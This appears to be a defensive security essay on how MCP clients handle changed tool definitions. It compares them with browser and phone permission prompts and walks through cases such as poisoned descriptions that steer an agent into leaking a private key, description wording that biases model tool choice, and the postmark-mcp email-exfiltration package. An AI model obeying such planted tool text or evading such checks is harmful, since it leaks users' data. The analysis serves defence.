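The change shows that if clients ask only when a tool gains new authority, the protection depends on what counts as new. Google's groups suited a settings screen, but a dishonest developer could ask for the least alarming permission in a group and add the most intrusive one later. A client that treated "network access" as a single category would have the same problem if a tool that fetched forecasts began sending data to an outside address.

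Organisations kept a stricter rule. In managed Google Play, the version of the store for companies and schools, an administrator has to accept an update's new permissions before users can download it. Google lets administrators sign up for email notifications, but OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when a frozen snapshot in ChatGPT needs review.

### How Chrome handles extensions that ask for more

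Chrome still asks for consent again when an updated browser extension needs more access. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, the browser compares the warnings for the permissions a user has already granted with the warnings for those the new version requires. If the update adds a warning, Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn it back on.

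Chrome compares warnings instead of the permissions themselves so it can ask less often. Some permissions, such as storing data, have no warning because Chromium's developers consider them relatively harmless. Others add nothing to what the extension can already do. For example, an extension that can read the user's full browsing history can already work out which sites they visit most.

Chrome also keeps old approvals. If an extension drops a permission and a later version requires it again, Chrome doesn't prompt users who granted it the first time. Trail of Bits' wrapper accepts a return to any tool definition the user has approved before. Both rules save people from answering the same question twice, but they also let a dishonest new owner of an extension or server reuse permissions that users gave to the previous owner.

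Developers can lose many users when an update requires new permissions. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes an update that needed control over websites' access to features such as cookies, the camera and the microphone. The extension lost 50,000 users within days, as many as it would normally lose in about ten weeks. It needed this control only to open two pop-up windows, but Chrome had no narrower permission for that.

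The response is striking, but we can't calculate a refusal rate from it because Maddock doesn't say how many people received the update. Maddock suspects that most of those who left had already stopped using the extension and removed it when the prompt reminded them that it was there. If so, the prompt did some good, since an unused extension with broad access is a risk, but we can learn little from these removals about whether active users would have examined the change.

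Developers often don't know what will trigger the prompt. In *Extensions disabled after update*, nem...@readcube.com (2023) had added four websites to the list on which an extension worked and didn't realise that this counted as a new permission. Chrome showed users a warning that the extension could now read and change their data on all websites. A Google employee suggested that this wording came from an older entry covering every address ending in .go.jp. If so, the prompt misled users about what had changed. Idrees (2025) complained in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* that Chrome had disabled an extension for all its users although the update requested no access to new sites.

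Suppliers also tell users to approve permission requests, as the SSH evidence suggested makers of agent tools would. When the password manager 1Password's browser extension needed a new permission, the company told users on its support page that Chrome's request was "genuine and safe to approve" and showed them how to turn the extension back on. This gives users useful confirmation from outside the browser, but it also teaches them to look for the supplier's reassurance instead of judging the request.

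At least one user, EnerJi in *1Password Beta Chrome Extension requires new permissions?*, first asked what had changed, because the extension already seemed able to do what the new permission described. Someone replied, took responsibility for a "big scary warning" that had appeared too early, and explained the planned feature. EnerJi had understood the permission's wording but couldn't tell from it why the extension needed the permission.

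Chrome's rule has changed how developers design extensions. Maddock made the required permission optional, so the extension asks for it only when a user needs the feature. Chrome never disables an extension for adding an optional permission. This is good for users, who get a narrower request when they can see its purpose. But a developer who fears losing users at every update also has a reason to ask for broad access at the start. A tool supplier could similarly publish one vague tool that accepts any command, so its definition would rarely need to change.

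The rule covers only part of the risk. An extension that can already read and change every website can start stealing passwords without any new permission, so Chrome would not prompt the user. The SchemaCaps rule has a similar gap for rewritten tool descriptions.

### Preferences and correct answers

Because phone prompts mostly concern preferences, a phone can try to predict what each user wants. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a program on participants' earlier answers and behaviour, and it predicted their decisions with 96.8% accuracy. It would prompt the user only when a prediction was uncertain. This makes sense for privacy, where the right decision is the one the user wants. But if a user approves every tool definition, a program that accurately predicts their decisions would approve a poisoned one too. The researchers also assumed that no app was trying to fool the program, which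 a client can't assume about tool suppliers.

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests when the app had explained why it needed the permission and 15.4% when it hadn't. An honest explanation helps people decide, but an attacker can write an explanation too. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong.

Explanations may have less effect than those figures suggest. If a user presses "Not now" on an app's own explanation, the app may never make the formal request, so the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision. Including these refusals would raise the refusal rate with explanations to roughly 28%, above the rate without explanations. This estimate is rough because some people may have dismissed the same explanation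 several times, but it makes the apparent benefit doubtful.

Many phone users refuse permissions because they expect the app to keep working and know they can change their minds later. A client with a frozen snapshot could offer much the same choice by letting the user postpone the decision.

Some legitimate changes to tools involve users' preferences. If get_weather starts to request the user's exact location to give better forecasts, there may be no attack, but some users would still object. A security reviewer can check that the supplier intended the change and that the data goes where the supplier claims, but can't know whether each user wants to share it. Even a platform that moves security decisions away from users may therefore have to ask them about changes like this one.

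## What a changed definition can and cannot show a reviewer

Even a reviewer who read every changed definition in full, without tiring, would miss some attacks because the text doesn't always reveal them. This happens in four cases.

| Case | Does a pin on the definition detect anything? | Does re-approval help? |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is plain in the new text | Yes | Yes, if someone reads it |
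| The new text looks innocent but steers the model | Yes | Not much, because a careful reader may well approve it |
| The text stays the same but the tool behaves differently | No | No, because the client never asks |
| The first approved version was already malicious | No | No, only the first review could have helped |

### Danger that a reader can see

Re-approval works best when the new text shows the attack. If a tool for adding numbers starts requesting a private login key, or a launch command changes into a reverse shell, as in the MCPoison case, an attentive reviewer has good reason to refuse.

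GitHub's own MCP server is a less obvious example. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two of its releases. If an agent asks for a new repository without specifying its visibility, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The definition changed along with the default, so a pin would flag the update and a reader could work out how the tool's behavior had changed. The same would be true of a return to 1.3.0.

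Even a visible change can cause harm if it comes while a call is waiting for approval. Suppose an agent reads the 1.4.0 definition and relies on the private default when it asks for a repository. Before the user approves the call, the operator goes back to 1.3.0, so the approved call creates a public repository. Kim and Kang tested this with a tool they had built, whose default changed while calls were waiting. The server announced the change, but the agent program left the waiting calls unchanged, and all 12 ran with the new default.

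A client could compare definitions again just before it sends each call. This check may still fail if a supplier runs old and new versions behind one address, as Kim and Kang did in another test, because the call could reach a different version from the one the client checked.

### Harmless-looking words that steer the model

A new description can change what the model does without containing a suspicious instruction. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They presented each pair in both orders because the models tended to choose whichever tool came first.

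One edit added a sentence that described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and said the model should call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar preference. Adding only that the tool was "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of more than four to one with GPT-4.1, but less than two to one with Qwen. Current models may respond differently.

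A pin would detect all these edits, but a reviewer would see ordinary advertising. Suppose the supplier of get_weather adds that the tool is actively maintained, which may be true. The model might then send it requests that used to go to a different weather server, along with the user's locations. The reviewer would have approved a change in who receives the data, although the new text didn't mention data.

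Honest suppliers also influence the model's choice of tools. Faghih and colleagues found that both models somewhat preferred tools whose descriptions included a usage example, as MCP's guidance recommends. A reviewer who refused every edit that made a tool more attractive would also refuse many real improvements.

Descriptions written to deceive can be hard to spot. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that descriptions tuned to mislead a model looked about as unsuspicious to people as ordinary ones. The approval screen may also omit some of what the model receives.

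A reviewer could measure the effect of a new description by giving a model the same requests with the old and new definitions, alongside the user's other tools, and comparing its calls. This would show whether the model had started calling get_weather for requests it used to handle with other tools. It would not show whether the supplier meant any harm, and it could miss wording that affects the model only in unusual situations.

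### The same text with different behaviour

Kim and Kang also found releases that had different effects even though their definitions matched in every relevant part. An older release of the reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, misread one argument as a command option and created a file. A later release rejected the same call. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call change the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked it.

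Both later releases were safer, but a reviewer who compared the old and new definitions would find no difference. A pin on the definition would therefore have missed the improvement, and it would also miss a return to the faulty version.

Version numbers don't reveal every change either. Chen and colleagues found their seven drifting tools by recording answers to fixed inputs and then sending the same inputs again eleven times. The answers had changed for three different reasons:

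- Three tools reported the weather or air quality, which had changed.
- One recommended pages from Amazon's documentation for software developers. Its answers drifted further from the originals over eight weeks, which the researchers attributed to the online service behind it.
- Three changed the wording of their error messages after the researchers reinstalled them. The server versions were the same, but the installer was free to choose a different version of a library they relied on.

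None of these changes was evidence of malice, but they show that approving a definition, or even a numbered release, doesn't guarantee how the tool will behave.

### The postmark-mcp package

The postmark-mcp attack of September 2025 changed a tool's behaviour without changing the text of its definition. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software, and the postmark-mcp package let agents send email through it. According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own public project. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

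Koi reports that nothing else changed, so the tool definition presumably stayed the same. An agent that used the tool would have seen its email go out normally.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so users had about two days to come to trust the package. Koi, however, presents the attack as a betrayal of trust the publisher had built over 15 working versions. Postmark says the package was an impersonation and that the company had not published its MCP server on npm. Checking who had published the package could therefore have stopped users from installing even the harmless versions.

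Koi estimated that the theft affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi calls these figures guesses. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

### A first version that was already malicious

If the first version a user approves is malicious, the pin records that text as approved, and every later comparison finds no change.

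The user's best chance to stop the attack is the first review, and a small study suggests people do poorly at it. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) set up an imitation directory of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server.

The researchers then told the participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One person found all four and eight found none. The average was 1.15, slightly below the 1.23 expected from picking four servers at random, although some participants may have named fewer than four. Most participants had looked at the source code. They all knew that the servers were not for real use, so they may have chosen them less carefully, but in the second task they were looking for attacks and still missed most of them.

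Some attacks succeed before there is any definition to review. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that posed as the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. As soon as someone installed the package, its code ran and sent out data that included the computer's name.

Descriptions can also be wrong from the start without any attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, spread over 35% of the 2,214 servers. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine but uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as asking for the user's approval before placing a trade but placed it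 without asking.

Most mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, and the most common kind was a description that overstated what the code could do. About a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly one tool in 40, involved undisclosed side effects. A model made these judgements, so the rates are approximate. But a reviewer who read only the PDF tool's description would have approved it for the wrong reason.

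### Pinning the package

Catching what the definition doesn't reveal requires other defences. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, found that existing defences for MCP mostly focus on the tools themselves, with gaps in the programs that run agents, the network connections and the supply chain through which servers reach users.

If a server runs on the user's own machine, the user can pin its package to a fixed version number, so that the installer fetches that release. A digest, which is a hash of the package's contents, also lets the installer check that nobody has swapped the files. Without a pin, the launch command may fetch the newest release. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found at least one unpinned package in 24.5% of 1,063 coding-agent setups that used MCP.

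Pinning postmark-mcp would have protected users who already had the harmless version 1.0.15, but not those who first installed version 1.0.16, which contained the attack. The pin also has to cover the packages a server depends on, which takes a lockfile listing the exact version of each. A lockfile could have prevented the changed error messages that Chen and colleagues saw, but it doesn't cover code that a server downloads while running, which Shen and colleagues list as another way to change a tool after approval.

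Pins can also keep users on old, faulty versions. Anyone who stays on DBHub 0.22.2 has a read-only mode that can fail. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) examined Java packages that relied on selected libraries. Of the packages that used one of these libraries directly, more than 60% had at least one outdated pin, and the outdated versions were a median of 370 days behind. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found in simulations of npm that pinning only the packages a project uses directly can increase its exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm selects the rest.

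Kim and Kang compared exact pinning with two alternatives in a small test of six pending calls. After a server update, three calls would still have their intended effect and three would make something public that should have stayed private. Exact pinning blocked all six, including the three safe ones, and approving the whole release let all six through. Kim and Kang's own system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others, but someone first has to study each tool's source code and describe its possible effects.

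When a supplier runs the server, users never receive a package they could pin. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the official registry were available only remotely by 22 August 2026, up from 42.6% of a smaller total in mid-July. The supplier of a remote server can replace its code at any time or move it to a different host, as Kraishan saw some suppliers do.

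The encrypted connection to a remote server gives a reviewer little help in judging a changed definition. Its certificate confirms that the client has reached the right address, but *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish whether the server should be supplying tools, or with what data. Agent programs typically accept a server's tools as a group, including any it adds later.

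### Testing what a tool does

Behaviour tests still work when the code is out of reach. Chen and colleagues' ProbeID works roughly like this:

1. When someone first approves a tool, the client sends it test inputs and stores the answers.
2. Before later use, the client picks a secret random sample of those inputs and sends them again.
3. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new answers with the stored ones.
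4. If they differ by more than a set amount, it refuses to use the tool.

Suppose a changed tool gives wrong answers to a share φ of inputs. The chance that m random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

With 32 tests, the client has an 81% chance of catching a tool that misbehaves on one input in 20, but only a 3% chance if it misbehaves on one in 1,000. The real chance is lower if the client tolerates some variation in the answers. At one tolerance setting, changes that affected one input in 20 went unnoticed on 14 of 22 tools. Stricter settings caught more changes, but in the test, one of them also refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

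The researchers also tried ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with versions that returned wrong values. Testing reduced the number of tasks that received at least one wrong value from 15 to nine. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the fault. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without the wrong values, so a user who checked only whether the agent had finished would not have noticed the faults.

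ProbeID compares answers, so it can't detect side effects that don't appear in them. For example, postmark-mcp presumably reported each email as sent, so its answers would have looked the same before and after the attack. A tool can also behave well during the tests and attack later, much as the Deadbugz server waited until after the third call. And if the stored answers came from a tool that was already malicious, the tests would only check whether it still gave the same answers.

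Testing is also awkward for tools that act on the world, because a client could end up sending hundreds of test emails. The researchers recommend testing such tools on a copy that can be reset. With a remote server, the supplier would have to provide that copy, and the user would have to trust that it matched the real tool. A full check could require up to 512 calls, which takes minutes on a slow remote tool.

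### Limiting what a tool can reach

Access limits can reduce the damage even when the first version was malicious, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Gaire and colleagues point out that proof of a tool's origin doesn't restrict what the tool can do. They recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each tool only the access its job requires.

A PDF converter that is supposed to work on the user's own machine can run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without internet access. It then can't upload the user's files, whatever is in its description. But MCP servers often have access to files, the network and system commands, as Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) note in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. They built a program that scans a server's code for risky capabilities and monitors what the server does in a sandbox. Its results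 could help a user decide what to restrict.

Limits work less well when an attack uses access that the tool needs. An email server has to send email, and an ordinary message can include a blind copy, so a rule that let postmark-mcp contact only Postmark would probably not have stopped the theft. A limit on the agent's calls, such as those ConLeash sets, would probably have failed too, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call.

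Sandboxing one server also doesn't stop a poisoned description from causing harm, because the model can act through other tools. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent read the private key and passed it to the addition tool, so the tool's server didn't need access to the user's files. Preventing this requires limiting the agent as well, or using a pin that keeps the new description from reaching the model.

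A user can't put a supplier's remote server in a sandbox. They can restrict only what the agent sends to it and what its credentials allow, for example by issuing a short-lived, read-only credential. Once the server has the data, the supplier can store it or pass it on without the client detecting it. Records that the supplier doesn't control may be the only way to find out. Koi and Postmark both told users of the fake package to check their email logs.
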